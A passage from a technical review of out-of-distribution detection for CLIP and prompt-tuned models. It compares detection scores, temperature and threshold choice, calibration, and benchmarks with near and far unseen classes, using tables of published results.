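| Oxford-Pets | 28.00 | 18.04 | 18.99 | 15.64 | 13.71 |

CoOp makes detection worse on three datasets and much better on Oxford-Pets. The three methods that involve training do worse than zero-shot CLIP in 8 of 12 comparisons, while Tip-Adapter, which only stores the labelled images, does better in all four of its comparisons. Results also differ greatly between detection scores. On Stanford-Cars, the same CoOp model accepts 17.85% of unseen images with MSP and 0.05% with MCM.

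This is surprising because CoOp's loss rewards a high MSP on known images. But FPR95 depends on the least confident 5% of known images, and images that fall between two similar classes may stay uncertain after training. The loss also doesn't stop the model from becoming more confident about unseen images. Ming and Li do not test this explanation, but their histograms for Stanford-Cars and SUN show that the MSP values of known and unseen images overlap heavily after fine-tuning.

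A team without unseen images has to pick a score before it can see any of these results.

### Two images and three scores

A small example with invented numbers shows how MSP goes wrong. Suppose a classifier has three class names. A known image matches two of them almost equally well, with similarities of 0.300, 0.295 and 0.200. An unseen image matches none of them well but matches one better than the others, with similarities of 0.240, 0.200 and 0.190. The third row of the table is a known image that resembles all three classes, as a photograph of a dog might if the classes were all dog breeds.

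| Image | Similarities | MS | MSP | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, torn between two classes | 0.300, 0.295, 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.62 | 0.3448 |
| Unseen | 0.240, 0.200, 0.190 | 0.240 | 0.98 | 0.3434 |
| Known, similar to all three classes | 0.300, 0.295, 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.62 | 0.3394 |

MSP scores the unseen image far above both known ones because it depends mainly on the best match's lead over the runner-up. That lead is 0.005 for the known images and 0.040 for the unseen one. At temperature 1, MCM correctly ranks the first known image above the unseen one, because its best match is 0.035 above its average similarity, compared with 0.030 for the unseen image.

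MCM gets the third image wrong, though. That image's best match is as good as the first image's, but its average match is higher, so the best match beats the average by only 0.018. MS ranks all three images correctly. This may be why MS worked better than MCM on Food-101 and Oxford-Pets, where every known image resembles many of the names on the list. MS has its own weakness, as the cluttered shop window showed earlier.

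Of the first two images, the unseen one has the higher softmax score at temperatures below about 0.15, and the known one has the higher score above that. Someone who has both images and knows which is which can therefore choose a temperature that gives the known image the higher score. With only the known image, there is no second score to compare, and so no basis for choosing one temperature over another.

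### Where the temperature comes from

Ming and Li write that MCM's temperature "needs to be tuned on the downstream dataset", but they don't report the value they used or the data they tuned it on, and the paper links to no code that would show either. If they tuned it on unseen images, their MCM results would break the rule against using OOD labels. They may instead have kept the value of 1 from the 2022 paper that introduced MCM, without any tuning.

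A comparison of the two papers doesn't settle it either. Both report zero-shot CLIP-B/16 with MCM on the same unseen collections, but the results differ:

| Known classes | FPR95 in the 2022 paper (%) | FPR95 in the 2023 paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 1.86 | 3.03 |
| Oxford-Pets | 1.70 | 3.02 |
| Stanford-Cars | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A different temperature or prompt could explain the gap, which matters most on Food-101. Compared with the 2022 figure, CoOp (2.71%), Tip-Adapter-F (2.40%) and CoCoOp (1.91%) would all be slightly worse than no fine-tuning, and only Tip-Adapter (1.59%) would still be better. On Oxford-Pets and Stanford-Cars, all four methods would still be better. This isn't a fair comparison, because whatever improved the baseline might also have improved the adapted models, but it shows that an undocumented setting can matter as much as the fine-tuning when error rates are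 this low.

On ImageNet-1k, Ming and Li's result probably doesn't depend on a specially tuned temperature, because several other groups ran CoOp with MCM themselves on 16 images per class and came within a point of it.

The theory behind MCM doesn't supply a temperature either. Ming and colleagues proved that, under their assumption about unseen images, MCM accepts no more of them than MS does if the temperature is above

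$$T = \frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda^{\text{wo}} + \delta - s_{(2)})}{K\lambda - 1}$$

Known images are enough to set $\lambda$ and $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$, the thresholds for MCM and MS. But they cannot be used to measure $s_{(2)}$, the second-highest similarity of an unseen image, or $\delta$, which limits how far $s_{(2)}$ can exceed the average of all but the highest similarity. Raising the temperature as far as possible does not solve this problem. If the threshold has to keep accepting 95% of known images, $\lambda$ approaches $1/K$ as the temperature rises, and $T$ then grows roughly in proportion to the temperature.

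Without unseen images, a team can reasonably either use MS, which has no temperature, or fix MCM's temperature at 1 in advance. Values well above 1 would give almost the same ranking, because MCM at temperature 1 already ranks images by how far the best match exceeds the average. Neither option is always better, since with CoOp, MCM works better on ImageNet-1k and MS works better on Food-101.

### Accuracy as a guide

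A team can use known images to measure reliably how often a model names known classes correctly. If more accurate models were also better detectors, the team could choose the most accurate one.

For zero-shot CLIP, a detector can be set up fairly well from known images alone. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, with ImageNet as the known classes. Among models pre-trained on the same source of data, accuracy correlated strongly with detection on five unseen collections. The relationship differed between sources, and at equal accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data detected unseen images better on three of the five collections than models trained on LAION, a public dataset of images and captions.

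The correlation was much less clear for 32 CLIP models whose image encoders had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Tu and colleagues scored these models with MSP and the zero-shot models with MCM, so the change of score may have weakened the correlation. But in Ming and Li's results, the most accurate of the four adapted models was not the best detector on any of the four smaller datasets, whether all were scored with MCM or all with MSP. On Stanford-Cars, a team that chose by accuracy would pick Tip-Adapter-F (83.40%) over Tip-Adapter (75.29%). With MSP, the team would then accept 14.92% of unseen images instead of 4.93%.

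The team also can't use accuracy to choose between MS, MSP and MCM. All three scores use the same similarities and leave the predicted class unchanged, so accuracy is the same with each.

### Known classes in the role of unseen ones

A team can turn some of its known classes into practice material. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, developed this idea into a general method for choosing a detector's settings:

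1. Pick $M$ known classes at random and set them aside as simulated unseen classes.
2. Train a classifier on the remaining classes. It has never learned the classes in step 1, so they really are unseen for this classifier.
3. Repeat with other random choices, which gives several classifiers, each with its own simulated unseen classes.
4. Search for the detector settings with the highest average AUROC across all these classifiers.
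5. Do this for several values of $M$, draw fresh samples from the same simulated data, and keep the value of $M$ that gives the best result on them.
6. Use the chosen settings with the original classifier, which was trained on all the known classes.

The method needs only the original training data, so it uses no OOD labels. However, it can take a lot of compute. On ImageNet-1k, Mondal and colleagues tried six values of $M$ with five random choices each, which means training 30 extra networks.

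Mondal and colleagues tested it on five detectors. Three have a single setting each. ReAct caps unusually high values inside the network, ASH removes low ones, and KNN measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image. The other two, VRA and PLF, reshape the network's internal values in more flexible ways and have three and seven settings, respectively. For comparison, they also tuned each detector on two kinds of artificial outliers: random-noise images and known images slightly altered to mislead the classifier.

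The method helped most with the flexible detectors. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, it gave the best AUROC in 10 of 12 tests each for VRA and PLF. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unseen ones, PLF reached 78.72% after tuning on held-out classes and 65.44% after tuning on noise. PLF has seven settings, which makes it easy to fit them to peculiarities of the noise. The results on ImageNet were less consistent. Mondal and colleagues write that PLF came first on all five unseen collections with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, but in their table it came first on three. For the detectors with one setting, no way of tuning was consistently best.

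A more demanding comparison is with tuning on real outlier images, which the OpenOOD benchmark supplies for choosing settings. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet-1k, in percent, averaged over the unseen collections that OpenOOD labels as near (similar to the known classes) and far.

| Detector | Near, real outliers | Near, held-out classes | Far, real outliers | Far, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
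| ReAct | 77.38 | 77.44 | 93.67 | 92.64 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 78.22 | 95.74 | 95.26 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 71.48 | 90.18 | 89.93 |
| VRA | 77.75 | 75.29 | 94.89 | 91.85 |
| PLF | 76.82 | 78.08 | 95.27 | 91.90 |

Tuning on held-out classes does as well as tuning on real outliers for near classes, except with VRA, and worse for far classes with every detector. ImageNet-200, a smaller benchmark, shows the same pattern, with four detectors slightly better on near classes and all five worse on far ones. This makes sense, because a class taken from the label list resembles the other classes on it. Mondal and colleagues had hoped that settings learned on such hard cases would also work on easy ones, and these results suggest that this comes at a price. (The comparison favours the real outliers on far classes, because they came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far test collections.)

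Known images were also a poor guide to how many classes to hold out. On ImageNet-200, the procedure selected a value of $M$ that gave ASH, KNN and PLF the lowest or joint-lowest average AUROC of the four values tried. The loss was only about one point, but it shows that the value that works best on simulated unseen classes may not work best on real ones.

Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, an older design than the vision transformers in most CLIP experiments, and they say the computation required is an obstacle for transformers. CoOp would need little computation, since each repetition would train only 2,048 numbers. The pet classifier's team could set aside 10 of its 37 breeds, train a prompt on the other 27 and check which temperature best separates the two groups. But the method brought little benefit in choosing settings like a single temperature. Also, the temperature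 that best detects a missing dog breed may not be the best for detecting foxes, and is even less likely to be the best for photographs of furniture.

### Choosing a detector from a description

In *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) choose a detector using results from earlier tasks. They first recorded the AUROC of 11 detectors on pairs of datasets, one with known classes and one with unseen classes. They then wrote a short description of each dataset and detector, used a language model to turn the descriptions into vectors, and trained a second model to predict each detector's AUROC on each pair from those vectors. For a new pair, MetaOOD predicts the AUROC of all 11 detectors and picks the detector with the highest. This takes seconds and uses no labelled test images.

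On 24 test pairs, the detectors MetaOOD chose had a better average rank than those chosen by 11 other methods, and all the differences were statistically significant. The other methods included always using MSP, choosing at random and asking GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o mini always recommended OpenMax, which happened to be the best detector on average.

The significance tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 24 pairs reuse a handful of datasets, so they are not independent trials. Qin and colleagues also say that no dataset in the test pairs appeared in training, yet they list Textures among the unseen collections for both training and testing.

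MetaOOD has a more basic problem here because it needs a description of the unseen dataset. Its description of CIFAR-10, for example, names all ten classes. Such a description counts as an OOD label in the sense used here, even though no individual image is labeled. A team that can describe the unseen classes could give CLIP their names directly, as Fort and colleagues did.

The results that Qin and colleagues collected also show why the description is necessary. With ImageNet as the known classes, the best detector was different for almost every unseen collection:

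| Unseen collection | Best of the 11 detectors | AUROC (%) | AUROC of OpenMax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | OpenMax | 73.66 | 73.66 |
| NINCO | Entropy | 81.80 | 81.04 |
| iNaturalist | OpenMax | 93.65 | 93.65 |
| Textures | ViM | 92.51 | 89.65 |
| OpenImage-O | MaxLogit | 89.25 | 88.34 |

The known images are the same in every row, so no rule based only on them could have picked the best detector each time. Always using OpenMax would still have come within 3 points of the best detector in every row. The Mahalanobis distance is a much riskier choice, reaching 89.78% on Textures but only 61.18% on iNaturalist. If the same holds for tuned CLIP, avoiding detectors that sometimes fail badly matters more than finding the best one. However, MCM was not among the 11 detectors, and MetaOOD cannot abstain when it is uncertain, a capability that Qin and colleagues list as future work.

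### What a threshold guarantees

After choosing a score, a team has to set the threshold. If the aim is to accept 95% of known images, as with FPR95, known images are enough to set it. This works with any score, even a poor one, because the share of known images below a threshold depends only on known images.

The team should set the threshold on images not used in training. The model fits its training images unusually well, so a threshold based on them would be too high and flag more than 5% of new known images. The number of images also matters. With four held-out images for each of 37 breeds, or 148 in total, the true share of known images flagged would typically be within 1.8 percentage points of 5%. This problem doesn't arise in a benchmark, because FPR95 sets the threshold on the known test images themselves.

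The share of unseen images that pass the threshold is another matter. CoOp with MCM had an FPR95 of 36.83% on ImageNet-1k in Miyai and colleagues' experiment with 16 images per class. Suppose that detector receives 10,000 images, 5% of which are unseen:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Unseen | 184 | 316 | 500 |
| Total | 9,209 | 791 | 10,000 |

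The detector lets 184 of the 500 unseen images through. It flags 791 images, but only 316 of them are unseen, so three in five flags are false alarms. Unseen images make up 2% of the accepted images, down from 5% of the full set. Zero-shot CLIP, with an FPR95 of 42.82% in the same experiment, would let 214 through, so fine-tuning catches 30 more unseen images out of 10,000 images. Misnamed known images would be much more common than missed unseen ones. CoOp's accuracy was 72.1%, so it would misname about 2,650 of the 9,500 known images, although the detector would flag some of them.

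These calculations use an FPR95 from a benchmark, but the team would not know the FPR95 in deployment, because it depends on which unseen classes turn up. In Ming and Li's experiments with ImageNet-1k, CoOp with MCM accepted as known an average of 37.74% of images from the four usual collections and 61.50% from ImageNet-O, whose photographs are especially hard to tell from the known classes. Out of 500 unseen images, that is about 189 and 308 respectively. Both cases use the same model and score, and the threshold is also the same because it depends only on the known images.

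The number of flags doesn't reveal the miss rate either. In the example, the team sees 791 flags where it would expect 500 if every image were known, so it can infer that some unseen images have arrived. But it would see the same number whether there were 306 unseen images and the detector caught them all, or 1,000 and it missed 659. Checking the flagged images by hand would show how many unseen ones the detector caught, but not how many it missed. To estimate the misses, the team has to check a sample of the accepted images, which means collecting examples of the unseen classes after all. Even then, the estimate covers only the classes that have appeared so far.

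A team can still choose a sensible threshold by deciding how many false alarms it can handle. If it has time to check 1,000 images in every 10,000, it can flag about 10% of known images instead of 5%, and it will catch at least as many unseen images. The team can measure the added false alarms from known images alone, but not how many more unseen images it will catch.

### Why calibration answers a different question

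A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

Fine-tuning can make calibration much worse. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, using the same kind of base-to-new test that the CoCoOp paper used for accuracy. The table gives the average expected calibration error in percent.

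| Method | Classes used in training | New classes, names supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 2.96 | 9.45 |
| CoOp with two added losses | 2.93 | 4.79 |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 | 3.71 |

CoOp's confidence tends to be too low on the classes it was trained on and too high on new ones. Temperature scaling, normally fitted on labelled images of known classes, corrects most of the calibration error on those classes but leaves the error on new classes at more than twice that of zero-shot CLIP. The two losses that Sharifdeen and colleagues propose work better. One encourages the correct class to lead by a similar margin on every image, and the other keeps the average and spread of the class vectors close to those of zero-shot CLIP. Without any correction, KgCoOp, another prompt-learning method, was slightly better calibrated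 on new classes than zero-shot CLIP, so prompt learning doesn't always make calibration on new classes worse.

In this test, the experimenters give the model the names of the new classes. A photograph of a fox then has a correct answer, "fox", and the test checks whether the model's confidence in its choice is justified. Without the name, every available answer is wrong, so a well-calibrated model would have zero confidence in its choice. But the softmax over 37 breeds always gives the top breed at least 1/37, or 2.7%, so no method can make the model well calibrated on such images as long as it has to choose a breed.

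Detection doesn't require good calibration, either. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so a correction that changes the confidence values but keeps their order can repair calibration without improving detection. The two goals can also favor different temperatures. At CLIP's default of 0.01, zero-shot CLIP is fairly well calibrated. At MCM's temperature of 1, its confidence on Oxford-Pets would be about 3%, although it names 89.10% of the images correctly. That confidence is useless as a probability, but zero-shot CLIP accepts only 3.02% of unseen images with MCM, compared with 28.00% with MSP. A team that chose the temperature by calibrating on known images would therefore end up close to MSP, the worse detector.

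There may still be a link between overconfidence on new classes and the poor results with MSP. CoOp made calibration on new classes worse on three of the four datasets in the MSP table (Food-101, Caltech-101 and Stanford-Cars) and better on the fourth, Oxford-Pets. Detection with MSP also got worse on the first three and better on Oxford-Pets. This could be a coincidence, and the sizes of the changes don't match. Calibration error rose most on Stanford-Cars, from 3.31% to 11.73%, but FPR95 rose least there. Even if the link is real, it doesn't extend to MCM. In Ming and Li's tests, CoOp improved detection with MCM on all four datasets.

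## Whether the test classes are close enough and new enough

In Ming and Li's experiments with Stanford-Cars, detectors that used MS or MCM accepted almost no images from unseen classes, but those images showed scenes, nature and close-ups of surfaces. A detector given only the phrase "a photo of a car" could probably have done as well, so the results are little evidence of whether the model can flag a car missing from its list. In practice, a classifier for car models will mostly receive photographs of cars. An unlisted car may look so much like several listed ones that its highest similarity score is as high as a known car's.

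Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) tested this harder case in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. They put a random 98 of the 196 car models on the label list and used the other 98 as unseen classes. Zero-shot CLIP with MCM worked well on a dataset of everyday objects split the same way, but struggled with car models, textures and satellite images.

The hardest test in Ming and Li's study used ImageNet-O, a set of unaltered photographs that tend to mislead ImageNet classifiers. CoOp accepted 61.50% of them with MCM, 70.75% with MS and 77.20% with MSP. The tuned detector is clearly weak on these images, but the table doesn't show whether tuning helped or hurt, because it has no zero-shot row. The images in ImageNet-O also aren't necessarily close in meaning to the known classes, since a photograph can mislead a classifier for other reasons.

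### Building a harder test

The simplest way to get unseen images is to take them from another dataset. Cappio Borlino and colleagues point out that if the two datasets cover similar things, some "unseen" images may show known classes, and if the datasets are very different, the test is too easy.

Three collections try to avoid both problems for ImageNet-1k. People checked the images in NINCO by hand to remove known classes. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both draw on the wider ImageNet collection, and SSB-hard uses classes close in meaning to the 1,000 known ones. But images from a separate collection can still differ from the known ones in how people took or selected them. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that detectors react more strongly to such differences than to a change of class. A detector could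 therefore do well on a near-class test by picking up these differences rather than the new classes.

Holding out some classes of a single dataset removes most of this difference. Noda and colleagues used this approach to build ImageNet-X:

1. Look up the parent of each ImageNet-1k class in WordNet, the lexical database that also supplies NegLabel's words. The 1,000 classes have 558 parents.
2. Split the classes under each parent into two halves.
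3. Combine the halves into 500 known and 500 unseen classes, with 25,000 test images on each side.

The dalmatian, for example, is a known class, and the Great Pyrenees is an unseen one. Not every unseen class has such a close relative among the known classes. The 1,000 classes have 558 parents, so at least 116 parents have only one class each and can't be split between known and unseen.

Earlier researchers also split ImageNet, but on a smaller scale. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-10, which copies the classes of CIFAR-10 in high resolution, and ImageNet-20, which adds similar classes as the unseen ones. Noda and colleagues consider these sets too small and say detectors already score near the maximum on them.

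Whether an unseen class is near the known classes also depends on the label list. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) tested zero-shot CLIP-B/16 with MCM on NINCO and SSB-hard. The average AUROC was 68.90% with all 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as the known classes, and 84.60% with only 200 of them and the same unseen images. A longer list is more likely to contain a name that fits an unseen image well.

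### Known objects in "unseen" images

A photograph from a collection of street scenes may contain a traffic light, which is an ImageNet class. The collection labels the photograph "street", so the benchmark counts it as unseen and records an error if a detector accepts it because of the traffic light.

Suppose that a share $c$ of the unseen images really shows known classes and that no detector can tell these images from other known ones. A perfect detector would then have

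$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{FPR95} = 0.95\,c$$

With 10% of such images, the best possible AUROC is 95% and the best possible FPR95 is 9.5%. That is enough to hide differences of a few points between methods.

*ClusterMine* (2025) estimates that about 60% of Places, one of the four collections in most of the tests so far, overlaps in meaning with the known classes. It estimates near-zero overlap for NINCOv2, a hand-picked collection. Of six methods, MCM had the highest AUROC on Places (92.32%) but the lowest on NINCOv2 (92.50%), so a comparison on Places alone would favor the method that did worst on the collection with less overlap.

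By the formula above, a 60% overlap would limit AUROC to 70%, yet MCM reached 92%. So most of the overlapping images can't look just like ordinary images of known classes. They probably show a scene with a known object somewhere in it. Whether a detector should accept such an image depends on the application. For example, it should if the goal is to find every traffic light, but not if the goal is to sort photographs by their main subject.

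This overlap may also affect comparisons between tuning methods. A prompt trained to recognise traffic lights better can accept more street scenes, which raises its error on Places. LoCoOp trains the model to ignore whatever surrounds the main object, so it may do better on Places partly because it overlooks known objects. Miyai and colleagues found that LoCoOp had one of its largest leads over CoOp on Places, which is consistent with this, but they did not separate the overlapping images from the rest.

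### Near classes reverse some of the rankings

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared near and far classes, using ImageNet-1k as the known classes. Zero-shot CLIP-B/16 with MCM had an AUROC of 91.33% on the far collections (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) and 68.90% on the near ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and scored with MSP had 85.23% on far classes and 76.02% on near ones, so CLIP was about 6 points better on far classes and 7 points worse on near ones. The larger CLIP-L/14 raised CLIP's near-class AUROC to 73.28% but made almost no difference on far classes.

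To see what training on the known classes adds, they compared three classifiers:

- a standard image classifier with all its weights trained on the known classes, here a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet
- a linear probe on CLIP's fixed image vectors
- zero-shot CLIP

They also combined all three into an ensemble, which they call COOkeD. It averages the probabilities that the three classifiers give to each class $k$:

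$$p_k = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(p_k^{\text{standard}} + p_k^{\text{probe}} + p_k^{\text{zero-shot}}\right)$$

The prediction is the name with the highest average probability. The detection score can be that probability (MSP) or the entropy of the averages, which also depends on the other names' averages. Neither score requires outlier images or tuned settings.

Averaging the probabilities first matters because it preserves disagreement between the classifiers. Suppose the three classifiers predict three different breeds for a fox, each with a probability of 90%. The average of their three MSPs is still 90%, but no single breed has an average probability much above 30%, so the ensemble's confidence is low, as it should be. Of the options that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried, averaging the separate MSPs gave the worst results.

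The table gives the near-class AUROC in percent, using MSP in every case. The unseen images come from NINCO for ImageNet-1k, CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-100, and held-out classes for the other two datasets.

| Known classes | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe | Standard classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 75.06 | 76.92 | 77.66 | 82.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.99 | 79.90 | 83.16 | 84.32 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% of training labels wrong | 73.99 | 74.55 | 71.56 | 78.00 |
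| PatternNet (satellite images) | 72.50 | 96.32 | 94.91 | 94.30 |
| Textures | 59.63 | 80.74 | 71.53 | 77.70 |
| ImageNet-1k with new styles at test time | 66.17 | 60.40 | 63.91 | 68.12 |

The probe's advantage over zero-shot CLIP is less than 2 points on ImageNet-1k, but almost 24 on satellite images and 21 on textures. CLIP's pre-training covered ordinary photographs well and probably included far fewer satellite images with useful captions, so labelled examples help much more with satellite images. A different temperature for zero-shot CLIP wouldn't close the gap, because its results with MCM (71.85% on satellite images and 61.84% on textures) were about the same as with MSP.

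This is encouraging for tuning on specialised tasks, but it doesn't directly apply to CoOp or Tip-Adapter, because the probe drops the class names and was trained on the full training set. PatternNet has 800 images per class in total, while few-shot methods use 16. Ming and Li found that a probe trained on 16 images per class from Caltech-101 did worse than adapted models that kept the names.

The result reverses in the last row of the table, where Humblot-Renaux and colleagues added corrupted images, artistic renderings and harder photographs of the known classes to the test. The probe's AUROC fell to 60.40%, below zero-shot CLIP's 66.17%, although it classified the known classes more accurately (61.94% against 59.22%). A team that checked only accuracy would conclude that the probe handled the new styles better than CLIP did.

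The ensemble is the most consistent choice, with the highest AUROC in four of the six rows, but it falls 2 to 3 points short of the probe on satellite images and textures. With new styles, the trained members can also lower the ensemble's AUROC. When scored with entropy and averaged over near and far classes, an ensemble of the ResNet-18 and zero-shot CLIP had an AUROC of 70.14%, and adding the probe lowered this to 68.70%. An ensemble of three zero-shot CLIP models of different sizes, with no training on the task, reached 74.76%, though one of them was larger than the CLIP model in the other two ensembles.

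Cappio Borlino and colleagues found a similar reversal with full fine-tuning of DINOv2, the image encoder trained without captions. When the unseen classes came from the same dataset as the known ones, fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 0.798 to 0.886. With ImageNet-1k as known and the four usual far collections as unseen, the best fine-tuned version reached 0.904, compared with 0.925 without fine-tuning. The near-class tests also covered more specialised subjects, so closeness may not explain the whole difference. Still, testing only on the far collections would have made fine-tuning look harmful.

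### Why negative labels fail on textures and satellite images

NegLabel, which adds 10,000 dictionary words as alternatives to the known class names, was one of the strongest methods on the usual datasets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested it on near classes. The table gives AUROC in percent for CLIP-B/16, first for near classes and then for far classes. The ensemble here includes a ResNet-50 and uses entropy as its score.

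| Known classes | MCM | NegLabel | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68.90 / 91.33 | 73.15 / 94.65 | 76.28 / 93.48 |
| PatternNet | 71.85 / 86.81 | 65.85 / 98.49 | 92.54 / 99.28 |
| Textures | 61.84 / 86.91 | 55.03 / 90.67 | 79.40 / 97.86 |

NegLabel improves on MCM for far classes in every row. For near classes, it does better than MCM on ImageNet-1k but worse in the two unfamiliar domains, where its AUROC on textures is only 5 points above chance.

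The reason may be that some held-out classes have names close in meaning to those of known classes. The known textures include "striped", "polka-dotted" and "woven", and the unseen ones include "lined", "dotted" and "knitted". As with "fox" and the dog breeds, NegLabel's selection rule probably leaves out the words that would identify these unseen classes. The 10,000 words it does pick are mostly irrelevant to close-ups of surfaces, and a chance match with one of them can lower a known texture's score as easily as an unseen one's. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues don't test this explanation.

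The same names show that part of the difficulty comes from the labels. A polka-dotted cloth is also dotted, so a detector can reliably accept "polka-dotted" images and reject "dotted" ones only if the two sets of photographs happen to look different. When known and unseen images overlap like this, Fang and colleagues' theory rules out reliable detection in general, whatever the model. The satellite classes include similar pairs, such as "sparse residential" (known) and "dense residential" (unseen), but the probe's AUROC of 96% shows that most of those classes are easy enough to separate with training.

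### Prompt-tuned CLIP on near classes

Noda and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on light fine-tuning and near classes. They trained CoOp and LoCoOp on 16 images per class with CLIP-B/16 and averaged the results over three runs. They scored CoOp with MCM and LoCoOp with GL-MCM, a variant of MCM that also uses individual image patches. They also tested NegPrompt, which learns negative prompts.

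Two of their tests come from specialised sources. iWildCam contains photographs from cameras that animals trigger in the wild. The label list has 91 species, and the unseen images show 90 other species or no animal. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and half of these types are known. In both tests, some test images come from new places or years, so they differ in appearance too. The table gives AUROC in percent.

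| Unseen classes | Zero-shot, MCM | CoOp, MCM | Zero-shot, GL-MCM | LoCoOp, GL-MCM | NegPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far collections | 90.52 | 92.38 | 92.08 | 93.49 | 92.73 |
| SSB-hard and NINCO | 63.72 | 67.54 | 67.43 | 67.77 | 76.91 |
| ImageNet-X | 74.32 | 76.63 | 75.36 | 73.74 | 80.95 |
| ImageNet-X with new styles | 68.83 | 69.41 | 70.79 | 68.40 | 75.14 |
| iWildCam | 76.42 | 71.35 | 72.46 | 65.50 | 57.62 |
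| FMoW | 52.80 | 56.44 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 56.33 |

(The zero-shot figure for SSB-hard and NINCO is lower than Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' 68.90%. They averaged the two collections, whereas Noda and colleagues pooled the images, which gives the larger collection more weight.)

On ImageNet, CoOp also helps with near classes. It gains 3.8 points on SSB-hard and NINCO and 2.3 on ImageNet-X, compared with 1.9 on the far collections. Liu and colleagues also found a modest gain on bird species. So Ming and Li's conclusion doesn't depend on easy unseen classes, at least for ordinary photographs. But the tuned detector is still weak, with an AUROC of 76.63% on ImageNet-X. When the images also change in style, CoOp's advantage shrinks to 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with three runs. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning* reports a related weakness in prompts designed for detection.

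Compared with zero-shot CLIP using the same score, LoCoOp's protection against backgrounds makes almost no difference on SSB-hard and NINCO and lowers performance by 1.6 points on ImageNet-X. This makes sense because a Great Pyrenees on a lawn and a dalmatian on a lawn differ in the dog, and background patches contain no information about the dog. Miyai, who co-wrote the comparison, also proposed LoCoOp, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased against it.

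NegPrompt's ranking depends heavily on the choice of test. It did worse than CoOp on far collections in Lu, Guo and colleagues' compilation of results, but in the table here it has the highest AUROC on all three near-class tests from ImageNet. On iWildCam it has the lowest AUROC, almost 19 points below zero-shot CLIP.

iWildCam is the clearest case of light fine-tuning doing harm. CoOp raised accuracy on the known species from 7.63% to 40.79% at familiar camera locations, while AUROC fell by 5 points. The frames without an animal might explain this. They show the same kind of forest or savannah as the training images, so a prompt that had absorbed those surroundings would accept them. LoCoOp's protection should then have helped, but LoCoOp lost 7 points compared with zero-shot CLIP and the same score. Noda and colleagues give no separate results for the empty frames, so the cause remains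 open.

Every method is close to guessing on FMoW, whereas the probe reached 96% on PatternNet, so knowing that the test images are satellite images is not enough to predict success. PatternNet's classes, such as tennis courts and bridges, can mostly be told apart from above, but FMoW's are types of facility whose purpose may be hard to see. The two studies also used different tuning methods and numbers of training images, which may contribute to the gap.

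Neither Noda and colleagues nor Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested Tip-Adapter or any other adapter, and Ming and Li tested adapters only on far collections, so none of the three studies shows whether adapters help with near classes. Indirect evidence suggests they might. Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that comparing CLIP's image vectors with stored images of the known classes worked much better than MCM when the unseen classes came from the same dataset. Tip-Adapter makes the same kind of comparison, but with far fewer stored images. When the known images came from a different visual style, comparing images with each other worked worse than comparing them with class names, so an adapter could have the same weakness.

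### Unseen by the task or by the model

Even the near classes in these tests are mostly things that people photograph and write about, such as dog breeds, birds and cars, so CLIP's pre-training data probably includes nearly all of them. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that it no longer makes sense to define "out-of-distribution" by category for such models. The models' training data has no fixed list of classes, and for most models nobody outside the company can inspect it, so a claim that a class is new to the model is "empirically unverifiable".

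They propose asking instead how well a model has learned to link an object to its name. They define an object as out-of-distribution if it is incidental to the scene or appears in an unusual form. To find such cases, they scored pairs of images and category names with CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2. A model flagged a pair if the similarity was below a threshold or if another category matched the image better. They labeled pairs "hard" if both models flagged them and "simple" if only one did. People then checked samples of the results. The benchmark contains about 40,000 yes-or-no items from everyday photographs and driving scenes.

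Lin and colleagues asked ten vision-language models that answer in words, including GPT-4o, questions such as whether an image contains a given object. Most were 20 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the hard cases than on ordinary ones, and they tended to miss objects that were there. This result is partly guaranteed, because Lin and colleagues chose images that were already difficult for two related models. It still shows that a model can recognize a category well and still miss an example of it.

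Most of OODBench covers known classes under covariate shift, and it doesn't test whether a model can reject an unseen class. For example, a half-hidden pedestrian still belongs to the class "pedestrian", so a detector that includes this class should accept the image.

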